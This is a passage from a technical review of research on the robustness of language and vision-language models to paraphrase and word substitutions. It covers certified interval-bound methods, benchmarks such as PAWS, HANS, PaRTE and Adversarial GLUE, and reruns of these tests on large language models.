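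The loss therefore penalizes a model that maps every question to the same vector, whereas the KL penalty does not. To make the task harder, Kant and colleagues filled the batches with questions that had different answers but were about the same picture or had similar wording. The loss also draws together the vectors of unrelated questions that share an answer, but gives paraphrases more weight. Training alternated between this loss and the ordinary one.

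Most of the paraphrases came from back-translation through many languages. The team kept those with a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original question and picked three for each. For comparison, it also tried questions from Shah and colleagues' generator.

| Model | Added training | CS(4) | Accuracy, VQA v2.0 validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | none | 39.87% | 66.04% |
| BAN | cycle-consistent | 48.18% | 66.77% |
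| Transformer | none | 51.82% | 66.46% |
| Transformer | generated questions | 51.85% | 64.50% |
| Transformer | generated questions, contrastive | 52.31% | 64.74% |
| Transformer | back-translations | 52.36% | 66.31% |
| Transformer | back-translations, contrastive | 53.99% | 66.98% |

The transformer had a higher CS(4) without paraphrase training than BAN had after cycle-consistent training. Changing the model therefore helped more than either kind of paraphrase training, at least for this pair of models. Contrastive training with back-translations raised the transformer's score by 2.2 points. Adding the back-translations as ordinary examples raised it by only half a point, so most of the gain came from the contrastive loss.

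The quality of the paraphrases also mattered. The generated questions left CS(4) almost unchanged and lowered ordinary accuracy by two points, which Kant and colleagues attribute to the questions' lower quality and smaller number. But Gan and Ng got gains from 25,000 unchecked rewordings, so some noise is tolerable. Back-translation can also fail on unfamiliar text. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, consistency training with back-translation scored 7.5 F1 points below ordinary training on a task that uses scientific articles, probably because the translation systems had not been trained on scientific text.

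### Proving that a word swap has no effect

All these methods train on a sample of possible rewrites, and an attacker can look for one outside the sample. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated that a typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ versions if every word can change to any of its listed substitutes, which is too many for any program to try. They instead used interval bound propagation, which computes limits on the model's output that hold for every version.

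A toy model can classify the two-word review "great film" by representing each word as one number, u for the first word and v for the second. It computes the score 2u − 3v − 0.5 and labels the review "positive" if the score is above zero.

| Position | Allowed words | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| u | great (0.9), good (0.7), terrific (1.0) | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| v | film (0.1), movie (−0.1) | −0.1 to 0.1 |

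The lowest possible score, from the smallest u and the largest v, is 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6. This is above zero, so all six versions are positive, and the calculation proves this without running the model on any of them. In a real network, the program computes an interval for every number in the first layer, uses those to compute intervals for the next layer, and continues to the output.

The intervals can be too wide. Suppose the model represents each word as two numbers, and the only allowed words are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest box around both also contains (0, 0), which corresponds to no word. If the score is the sum of the two numbers minus 0.5, both words score 0.5, but that corner scores −0.5. The model is robust here, but the method can't prove it, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a harmful swap exists.

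To get tighter limits, Jia and colleagues trained networks to minimize a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss that the intervals allow. They started with narrow intervals and widened them gradually. They also let the network adjust its word vectors so that the intervals fitted the allowed words more closely.

They then attacked the models with word swaps and measured how many inputs the models still classified correctly.

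| Training | IMDB reviews | SNLI entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| Data augmentation | 35% | 71% |
| Interval bounds | 75% | 75% |

Augmentation came close to the interval method on SNLI, where the attacker could change only the short hypothesis. It did much worse on long reviews, which have far more possible versions, so a sample misses more of them.

If an attacker may change only a few words, a box for the whole sentence is larger than necessary because it allows every word to change at once. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) found a smaller region for up to δ swaps. They took each version of the sentence that differs by one swap and multiplied its distance from the original by δ. The region between the resulting points and the original contains every version with up to δ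 swaps. With δ = 2, the sentence with swaps A and B lies halfway between the points for A and B. Checking the region takes only two passes through the network, whereas even the short sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 versions with up to three typos from neighboring keys.

Huang and colleagues report only a small loss of ordinary accuracy, but their networks were shallow. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that with BERT the intervals become too loose to prove anything, because they grow exponentially with the number of layers. A developer who wanted this guarantee therefore had to give up the most accurate models of the time. SAFER, a certified method based on random word swaps, added some robustness, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% in the same 2022 comparison. The paper's own method certified 76.45%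 accuracy on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

These guarantees cover only the swaps on the list. Huang and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover SCPN's restructured sentences and back-translations. A certified model could still change its answer when a writer moves a clause or turns an active sentence into a passive one.

### New rewordings and changed meanings

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, tested transfer to Gan and Ng's questions without training on paraphrases. During training, they replaced the vectors of randomly chosen words with the average of a few similar words' vectors, and used a penalty to keep BERT's internal representations of the altered text close to those of the original. The table gives F1 for the smaller version of BERT.

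| Words altered in training | Original questions | Ordinary rewordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 85.3 | 2.7 |
| Question and passage | 88.9 | 86.3 | 2.6 |
| Question only | 88.0 | 86.2 | 1.8 |

Altering both the question and the passage raised F1 by a point on the reworded questions and by almost as much on the originals, so the model became better at the task but hardly less sensitive to wording. Altering only the question closed about a third of the gap in F1 between original and reworded questions. On the 56 adversarial questions, F1 rose from 56.6 to 60.8 with both altered and to 65.5 with only the question altered, though Xu and colleagues warn that scores on such a small set fluctuate.

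The evidence is mixed on whether such training makes a model overstable, so that it ignores real changes in meaning. In the 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues, resistance to synonym swaps came with more failures on antonyms. But Xu and colleagues' training on both question and passage also raised BERT's F1 on AddSent, a test of overstability, from 52.9 to 57.0. Ordinary synonym augmentation, which Asai and Hajishirzi tried for comparison, did not make their models noticeably more overstable. They measured violations of their rules, many of which require a changed answer. Violations were nearly unchanged on WIQA, at 12.3% against 12.0%, and fell on QuaRel from 19.2% to 14.5%.

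A model that ignored its input would score poorly on ordinary accuracy, but accuracy can miss smaller losses of sensitivity, as PAWS had shown for models trained on Quora. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Kant and colleagues report a test on matched questions that need different answers, so part of the gain in consensus scores could have come with a loss of sensitivity that they did not measure.

Certified training carries a particular risk because it requires the same label for every swap on the list, even one that changes the meaning. Jia and colleagues based their list on Alzantot and colleagues' substitutes, which come from the same counter-fitted vectors as TextFooler's change of "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". If a list allowed that swap, a model could be certified only if it gave both phrases the same label.

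## 2019 to 2023: Whether pretraining made models more robust to paraphrase

From 2019 most researchers started from a pretrained model, and many hoped that training on billions of words would make it less dependent on exact wording. Whether it did depends on the measure, which could be accuracy on reworded inputs, the accuracy lost when the wording changes, or the number of answers that change. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

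The F1 scores Gan and Ng reported for their ordinary rewordings of SQuAD questions illustrate this. BERT is the only pretrained model of the three.

| Model | F1, reworded | F1 lost | Shortfall from 100 | Growth of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.63 | 3.15 | 9.22 to 12.37 | 34% |
| DrQA | 74.25 | 2.00 | 23.75 to 25.75 | 8% |
| BiDAF | 73.51 | 3.34 | 23.15 to 26.49 | 14% |

BERT is far more accurate than DrQA on the reworded questions, yet it loses more points. Its shortfall from a perfect score grows by about a third, partly because it started small. A weak model has fewer right answers to lose, and rewording can turn some of its many wrong answers into right ones. On the 56 adversarial questions, BERT loses the fewest points, but its shortfall grows the most, by a factor of 3.4. These scores don't show how many answers changed.

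### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

The best early evidence that pretraining improves robustness came from tests that didn't rewrite any text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. They used seven datasets and thirteen models, including LSTMs, convolutional networks (which look for short patterns of words) and several variants of BERT. In one experiment, the models learned from full-length IMDb reviews by ordinary viewers and classified short sentences by professional critics.

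| Model | Viewers' reviews | Critics' sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91.3% | 79.9% |
| Convolutional network | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT-base | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| BERT-large | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.3% | 91.0% |

The LSTM and BERT-base were almost equally accurate on the viewers' reviews, but the LSTM lost about 11 points on the critics' sentences and BERT-base lost about four. Higher starting accuracy therefore can't explain BERT's advantage here. The advantage was less clear when the models were trained on critics' sentences and tested on viewers' reviews. BERT-base then lost 4.4 points, while one of the convolutional networks lost 3.8.

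The largest differences appeared in the task of rating how similar two sentences are. One LSTM trained on headlines had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of headlines, but about zero with ratings of other news sentences. RoBERTa's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.76. On restaurant reviews, testing models on a different cuisine from the one they were trained on made little difference to most of them, pretrained or not.

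A critic and a viewer may express the same opinion in different words, so these tests are somewhat relevant to paraphrase. But the reviews also differ in length and content, and no review is paired with another that has the same meaning. The experiments measure lost accuracy and cannot show whether a model would change its answer if a sentence were reworded.

### Changed answers from bag-of-words to GPT-3

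In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) directly counted how often models changed their answers when the text was paraphrased. Their test set, PaRTE, consists of reworded sentence pairs from an older series of entailment contests.

1. A paraphrase generator trained on PAWS wrote three versions of each premise and hypothesis, 14,400 sentences in all.
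2. A filter removed versions that shared too many words with the original, leaving 2,449.
3. Crowdworkers rated grammar and similarity of meaning, and the team kept 1,350 sentences.
4. The team combined these into 1,178 reworded pairs and read them to check that the correct label still applied. They dropped 52 pairs in which it might not.

The last step was necessary because a small change in meaning can alter what a sentence entails, even if readers consider the two versions equivalent.

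The team trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on the remaining 1,126 pairs. GPT-3, a much larger pretrained model, received no task training and had to answer whether the premise entailed the hypothesis. With only two labels, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the published accuracies and overall flip rates are enough to calculate the last two columns.

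| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Flip rate, all pairs | Flip rate, first right | Flip rate, first wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 54.0% | 54.7% | 15.3% | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| BiLSTM | 51.6% | 51.2% | 16.7% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| BERT-large | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 17.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-3 | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% | 7.4% | 21.9% |

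Accuracy barely moves for any model, although the bag-of-words model changes its answer on 172 pairs, from right to wrong on 82 and from wrong to right on 90.

The three pretrained models changed fewer answers than the two older models, and the gap of more than five points is too large to be chance. Chance could explain the differences among the pretrained models. When both sentences were reworded instead of one, the pretrained models' flip rates rose by another 3.6 to 5.0 points.

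The pretrained models' advantage came entirely from pairs they first answered correctly. On pairs they first got wrong, they changed their answers at least as often as the older models did. A model with fewer errors has fewer pairs that it first gets wrong, which lowers its overall flip rate.

A model's accuracy also determines how often it would flip if its errors on the two wordings were unrelated. GPT-3 would flip on about 32% of pairs and the bag-of-words model on about 50%. GPT-3's actual flip rate is 32% of the rate expected from unrelated errors, compared with 31% for the bag-of-words model, 29% for RoBERTa and 24% for BERT. By this standard, GPT-3 is no steadier than a model that ignores word order, and much of the improvement in flip rates accompanies better accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two older models were close to guessing.

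### A few hundred counterexamples

A model should also notice when similarly worded sentences differ in meaning. Tu and colleagues tested this with HANS, for entailment, and the Quora part of PAWS, for paraphrase identification. They included a BERT-base that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. It has the same architecture and size as the pretrained BERT-base, so any difference between the two comes from pretraining.

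| Model | HANS | PAWS, Quora part |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% | 39.5% |
| Best constant answer | 50% | about 72% |

Pretraining clearly helped on HANS. On PAWS it did not, and every model scored far below a program that always answers "no".

Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models were learning from rare training examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. By their count, MultiNLI has 727 examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. To test the idea, they removed non-entailment examples from the training data, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than the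 models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop.

Quora has only 247 comparable examples. The pattern in PAWS is also harder to learn than the one in HANS, whose sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex structures. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from each dataset, all quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

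Training on several tasks at once helped models learn more from the few Quora counterexamples. Tu and colleagues added three entailment collections to the Quora training data, and accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT-base and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa-base. When they then removed 228 Quora non-paraphrases with complete word overlap from about 364,000 training pairs, BERT's accuracy dropped to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Most of the gain therefore depended on these few pairs. The added training reduced the bias toward "yes" but did not make the models reliable, since even the improved scores were well below what always answering "no" would achieve.

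### Attacks selected to fool BERT and RoBERTa

Pretrained models did much worse on *Adversarial GLUE*, a 2021 benchmark that applies 14 kinds of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. For the automatic attacks, the team generated examples against a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept an example only if all three misclassified it, and human annotators then checked its label.

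| Model | Ordinary GLUE score | Adversarial score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5-large | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 |

The ordinary scores differ by less than eight points and the adversarial scores by 27, so high accuracy on a standard test is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. ELECTRA, for example, has the best ordinary score but the second-worst adversarial score.

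Choosing the examples with versions of BERT and RoBERTa puts those two models at a disadvantage. The tested versions started fine-tuning from different random values, but they probably share many of the same weaknesses. This helps explain how BERT could score below chance. The other models also failed on many of the examples, so the weaknesses are not limited to BERT and RoBERTa.

*Adversarial GLUE* compares only pretrained models, so it cannot show whether pretraining helped. Most of its 4,978 test items are not paraphrases in the ordinary sense, including 1,946 with typos or added distractions. On the 672 items with altered sentence structure, which include SCPN's paraphrases, BERT scored 44.9%, RoBERTa 50.5% and ALBERT 63.8%.

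The benchmark's filtering removed examples for reasons other than invalidity, though it is sometimes mistaken for a measure of validity. The paper's summary reports that about 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled annotators. But according to the detailed account, an automatic filter removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they did not fool all three models or changed more than 15% of the words. Of the examples that reached the annotators, roughly half to 70% failed because people disagreed on the label or chose a different one. TextFooler's success rate on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 9.0% after all the filtering, but many of the discarded attacks may have been valid.

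### Scrambled sentences

A model can also give the same answer after a rewording because word order has little effect on its output. Three teams tested this by scrambling sentences. A scrambled sentence is normally not a paraphrase and often has no correct label, so an unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong. Still, a very high rate of unchanged answers suggests that the original answers depended mostly on individual words.

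Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, started with examples that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had classified correctly, with equal numbers of each label. They then shuffled the words or swapped two nouns in one sentence of each example. The table gives the average share of answers that stayed the same.

| Task | Words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
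| Entailment | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Duplicate Quora questions | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Paraphrases from the news | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Sentiment | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does this text answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

Half of the Quora question pairs were not duplicates, so a model that answered "not a duplicate" for every scrambled question would keep 50% of its answers. The models kept 83.2%, so they must have still answered "duplicate" for at least 66% of the real duplicates. In one example, a question about how smoking marijuana can give you lung cancer was scrambled into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

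The sentiment result is less troubling because a reader can still guess that a scrambled sentence containing "thrilling" and "performances" is favorable, and swapping two nouns rarely turns praise into criticism. The models' results on grammar also show that they could respond to word order when the task required it.

Pretrained models often gave confident answers to meaningless input. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted the words of MultiNLI hypotheses alphabetically. Crowdworkers judged 94% of a sample of sorted sentences meaningless, compared with 8% of ordinary ones. RoBERTa-base kept its original answer, right or wrong, on 79.1% of all items. Its average confidence was about 95% across all the destructive changes the paper made to hypotheses.

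Hendrycks and colleagues had found that pretrained models were better at giving low confidence to unfamiliar kinds of text. They set a confidence threshold so that a film-review classifier would flag 95% of texts from other sources. At that threshold, BERT-base wrongly flagged 33% of film-review sentences, while the LSTMs wrongly flagged 85% or more. Confidence is a poor way to detect scrambled text, perhaps because scrambling keeps the familiar words.

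Only Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, compared pretrained models with older ones. They made 100 scrambled versions of each entailment pair, with no word in its original position. On MultiNLI pairs that a model had classified correctly before scrambling, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to 70.7% of the scrambled versions, compared with 80.0% for a BiLSTM and 84.2% for InferSent, another LSTM-based model, so RoBERTa was more sensitive to word order than the older models. On the simpler SNLI pairs, RoBERTa and the BiLSTM were almost equally sensitive, and on a Chinese collection the BiLSTM was slightly more sensitive.

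In the study, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 scrambles for 98.7% of MultiNLI pairs. This figure is easy to misread, because a program that guessed among the three labels would almost certainly do the same for every pair. The 70.7% figure is more informative, since guessing would produce about 33%.

People found scrambled pairs hard to classify. Sinha and colleagues gave two experts 200 pairs that RoBERTa had classified correctly, and the experts got 58% and 38% right.

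These results make the low flip rates in PaRTE harder to interpret. Pretrained models may give the same prediction after a paraphrase partly because they match words, which would also lead them to give the same prediction when the words are in a meaningless order. PaRTE reduces this problem by filtering out paraphrases that share most of their words with the original.

### What size, data and fine-tuning explain

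Larger models made fewer errors on difficult examples, but their scores did not consistently fall less when the text changed. BERT-large scored nine points higher than BERT-base on HANS. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, however, both models' scores fell by the same amount when the text changed from viewers' reviews to critics' sentences, and BERT-large's score fell more in the other direction. Phrasing still affects much larger models. Janeiro and colleagues tested four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and rewording only the correct options raised their scores by 5 to 9 points.

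The amount of pretraining text has a clearer effect. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* reports an experiment with RoBERTa models pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The model pretrained on the least text had 45 million parameters, the others had 125 million, and all received the same fine-tuning. The task was to decide whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, learning that a bowler's ball fell in the gutter makes a strike less likely. The test set has 5,684 human-written paraphrases of 750 such problems, all checked by one of the researchers.

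The study measures consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of a problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, then

P_C = 1 − 2 · E[θ(1 − θ)],

where E is the average over problems. A model that gets 80% of the wordings right on every problem has a consistency of 0.68. One that gets every wording right on 80% of the problems, and every wording wrong on the rest, has a consistency of 1, with the same accuracy.

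Consistency rose with every increase in pretraining text, and rose fastest up to 100 million tokens. Beyond that, wording accounted for a roughly constant share of the variation in whether answers were correct. The later gains in consistency thus largely accompanied gains in accuracy, as the PaRTE results also suggest.

Fine-tuning on more examples, by contrast, made models less consistent. Models trained on 5% or less of the task data gave the same answer to nearly everything, so they were highly consistent but only about 50% accurate. Their consistency is therefore no reason to prefer less fine-tuning. As models learned to distinguish between problems, they also began to give different answers to some paraphrases of the same problem.

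Longer fine-tuning on the same examples can help with the rare patterns. Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes through the data. BERT-base stopped improving on ordinary test data after about three passes but kept improving on HANS and PAWS until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off would miss this gain.

What a model learns about word order also depends on the fine-tuning task. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. The share of MultiNLI pairs with at least one correctly labeled scramble fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would score if it gave every scramble the same label, while accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that adding an "invalid" label during fine-tuning also made BERT models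 highly sensitive to word order. The models could use word order, but ordinary fine-tuning evidently did little to encourage it.

Most comparisons between generations change several things at once. BERT and a BiLSTM differ in design, size and pretraining, and even the older models often used word vectors learned from large collections of text. One set of vectors that Hendrycks and colleagues used came from 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT, so the amount of text cannot fully explain any difference in robustness. RoBERTa used about ten times as much text as BERT, but its training procedure also changed. Para-SQuAD, the question set by Alting von Geusau and Bloem, does not help isolate the effect of pretraining because it was designed for models that were already pretrained.

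Tu and colleagues compared BERT with and without pretraining and measured how the models responded to changes in meaning. The comparison of RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text measured responses to paraphrase. These are the cleanest comparisons, but neither tested the same models on both, so it remains uncertain how much of the added consistency under paraphrase came from a better grasp of meaning.

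## 2022 to 2026: The old test sets run on large language models

Researchers can run an old test on a large language model by fine-tuning the model on the task first, as they did with BERT, or by prompting it. Prompting means describing the task in words, sometimes with a few worked examples, without further training. A fine-tuned model may learn shortcuts from the task's training data, while a prompted one may apply a different standard for what counts as a paraphrase from the one used to label the test.

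Most direct re-use of the old test sets dates from 2023 and 2024 and involves models with at most 13 billion parameters. There appear to be no published runs of these tests on the leading models of 2026, so each verdict below applies only to the models in its row.

| Finding from before 2022 | Verdict | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Models mistake shared words for shared meaning (PAWS) | Persisting | Fine-tuned, up to 13 billion parameters, 2023; prompted, 7 and 8 billion, 2023 and 2024 |
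| Accurate models fail simple CheckList tests | Persisting, but no separate result for invariance tests | Fine-tuned, up to 13 billion, 2023 |
| Attacks designed for a model mislead it | Persisting | Fine-tuned, up to 13 billion, 2023 |
| Ordinary rewordings of SQuAD questions cost a few points | Reduced | Fine-tuned, up to 13 billion, 2023 |
| Adversarial rewordings of SQuAD questions cost many points | Reduced | Fine-tuned, up to 13 billion, and prompted, 7 billion, 2023 |
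| Visual models seldom answer all four wordings correctly | Untested | None found |
| Entailment models rely on word overlap (HANS) | Gone for one shortcut, reduced for two | Fine-tuned, up to 13 billion, 2023 |

### PAWS and other paraphrase pairs

In the widest rerun, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. After training on Quora question pairs, T5-11B had 92.1% accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs but only 50.8% on the Quora part of PAWS. No other model did noticeably better on PAWS.

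BERT had scored about 34% on these pairs and RoBERTa-large about 40%, so models have improved somewhat, but always answering "no" would score about 72%. If T5-11B accepted 97% of the true paraphrases, as BERT did, it rejected about a third of the non-paraphrases, while BERT rejected about a tenth.

The team also prompted Mistral-7B with eight worked examples and reports two PAWS scores for it, 30.3% and 57.2%. The lower score is reported alongside an accuracy of 40.7% on ordinary Quora pairs. Always answering "yes" would score about 28% on PAWS and 37% on the Quora pairs, so in that run Mistral probably called nearly everything a paraphrase.

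Michail and colleagues prompted a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compressed to save memory, on the translated PAWS-X sentence pairs. In their prompts, they described the relation between the sentences in three ways, with and without four labeled examples from PAWS.

| Wording in the prompt | Error, no examples | Error, four examples |
|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 40.7% | 34.1% |
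| "expressing the same content" | 38.1% | 33.2% |

The first prompt did no better than always answering "no", which would be wrong on the 44% of pairs that are paraphrases. It also led Llama to label 79% of the English PAWS training pairs as paraphrases, although only 44% are, so the old bias toward "yes" remains.

Testing on PAWS-X alone understates how well Llama recognizes paraphrases. PARAPHRASUS, a benchmark by Michail and colleagues, combines ten test sets. Three contain both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Five contain only non-paraphrases, such as pairs from entailment collections in which one sentence doesn't follow from the other. Two contain only paraphrases, some of them from an annotation manual that lists different ways to express the same meaning. The table gives average error rates for prompts without examples.

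| Test sets | XLM-R, fine-tuned on PAWS | Llama, "paraphrases" | Llama, "semantically equivalent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 34.2% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Only non-paraphrases | 30.0% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Only paraphrases | 18.3% | 11.8% | 41.0% |
| Average of the three rows | 27.5% | 20.9% | 27.9% |

XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, had an error of only 15.2% on PAWS-X, but Llama with the simplest prompt did better overall. With the second prompt, Llama was much stricter, accepting hardly any false paraphrases but rejecting 41% of the real ones.

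Some of Llama's mistakes resemble those that CheckList found in RoBERTa. Under all three prompts, Llama classified "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl" as non-paraphrases. One of the ten sets has 338 very similar sentence pairs, which a semantics expert and a student labeled for the benchmark. Always answering "no" would give an error rate of 32% on this set. Llama's lowest error rate was 37.6%, and XLM-R's was 54.1%.

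Larger prompted models seem to do better. *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 performed well on PAWS-X, with PaLM 2 ahead in every language. Llama 2 and Mistral did worse, but the gap was smaller than on some other tests. The team could not rule out that models had seen the dataset during training, so it is unclear how much the larger models still rely on the word-overlap shortcut.

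### CheckList

Gupta and colleagues ran CheckList's tests on the 19 models after fine-tuning them for Quora questions and for SQuAD. Every Quora model had more than 89% accuracy on the ordinary test data, but accuracy on the CheckList tests was as low as 51%, for the smallest OPT model. Each model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 Quora tests and below 60% on 15% to 35% of them, depending on the model.

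Larger models generally did better, but the gains leveled off well short of a perfect score. On several tests, accuracy fell by ten points or more from one model size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, did no better than T5-11B.

On seven tests, no model exceeded 60%. Some of those failures may come from errors in the tests, since Luz de Araujo and Roth had found apparently wrong labels in one of the released Quora tests. The scores also combine invariance tests with the other two types, so they don't show whether models have become less sensitive to changes in names or synonyms.

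*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) builds on the same approach for prompted models. No one appears to have published a run of the original suite on a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Adversarial GLUE and attacks made afresh

*Adversarial GLUE* is a poor test of newer models because its automatically generated examples were kept only if they misled versions of BERT and RoBERTa. A newer model with different weaknesses can do well on them. *DecodingTrust* (2023) used the benchmark to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without worked examples in the prompt, and *Robustness Over Time* (2023) used material from the benchmark to test successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

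*An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) argues that examples transferred from other models, including those in AdvGLUE's successor, AdvGLUE++, cannot properly measure the robustness of a model such as GPT-3.5. It proposes prompting the model to write an attack on itself instead. In one case, adding ":)" to the text changed GPT-3.5's answer.

Small samples are another problem. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used the benchmark's development set because the test set was not public. The development set has only 78 Quora items and 121 MultiNLI items. An accuracy near 50% on 78 items has a margin of error of about 11 points.

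Attacks designed for the model under test avoid the transfer problem. Gupta and colleagues ran five on their fine-tuned models, including TextFooler. By the usual measure, TextFooler succeeded on 94.9% of the MultiNLI items that GPT-2 XL had first answered correctly. The team then counted a success only if two further conditions held:

- the correct label had not changed, according to GPT-4
- a separate detector, trained on TextFooler's own output, had not flagged the text as an attack

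With these conditions, the success rate fell to 6%. This figure measures GPT-2 XL and the detector together, so it does not show that the model itself was robust. TextFooler changed the correct label in about 40% of cases on average across the models. If the rate for GPT-2 XL was similar, at least half the rewrites misled the model without changing the correct label, and the detector caught most of them. A detector trained on a different attack might catch fewer.

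GPT-4's labels are also uncertain on such text. When one of the researchers checked a sample of the MultiNLI rewrites, 35% of those by TextFooler were too garbled or ambiguous to label. On the rest, GPT-4 agreed with the researcher 80% of the time. The vulnerability persists, but the reported success rate exaggerates it, as it did in 2020.

### Reworded SQuAD questions

Models fine-tuned on SQuAD have clearly improved on the questions that Gan and Ng reworded in 2019. The table gives F1 scores, and each 2023 score is the highest from any model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned.

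| Questions | BERT, 2019 | Points lost | Best model, 2023 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,062 ordinary rewordings | 87.63 | 3.15 | 92.6 | 1.4 |
| 56 adversarial rewordings | 63.18 | 26.13 | 85.9 | 8.1 |

The 2019 losses are relative to the original wording of the same questions, while the 2023 losses are relative to SQuAD as a whole. BERT scored nearly the same on the full set as on the original versions of the ordinary rewordings. The original versions of the 56 questions were slightly harder, so rewording may account for less than the full 8.1 points. That figure is also uncertain because it comes from so few questions.

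Even the smaller loss is noticeable relative to the best model's error rate. On the ordinary rewordings, that model's shortfall from a perfect score grew by about 23%, from 6.0 to 7.4, while BERT's grew by 34%.

Mistral, prompted with eight examples, scored 76.5 on the adversarial rewordings, 7.5 points below its score on SQuAD. Its published score on the ordinary rewordings is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the fine-tuned models' best score and implies a SQuAD score ten points higher than Mistral's other results do.

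The performance of OpenAI's older prompted models dropped more on a different set of rewordings. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) back-translated SQuAD questions and gave them to four models without worked examples.

| Model | F1, original | F1, back-translated |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 83.06 | 71.06 |
| text-davinci-001 | 73.17 | 62.47 |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.44 | 69.04 |
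| text-davinci-003 | 67.19 | 59.90 |

These losses of 7 to 12 points are compatible with the smaller ones because they were measured on different questions. Gan and Ng kept only rewordings that two people had accepted. Back-translation can drop part of a question, so some of the changed answers may not be mistakes. Nobody seems to have run Gan and Ng's questions on a newer model.

### VQA-Rephrasings

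*Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023), a survey, still lists the consensus score among the field's measures. But there appears to be no published score on VQA-Rephrasings for a large vision-language model, which combines a language model with a network that processes images. The best CS(4) among the models that Kant and colleagues compared in 2020 was 53.99%, and it is unclear whether current models would do better.

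Newer test sets show that models are still sensitive to wording. *MM-R³* (2024) compares nine models on reworded questions. Because the testers had turned off random variation, BLIP-2 and a version of LLaVA always gave the same answer when the exact question was repeated, but they were much less consistent when it was reworded. GPT-4V was the most accurate model, but Qwen-VL-Chat was more consistent.

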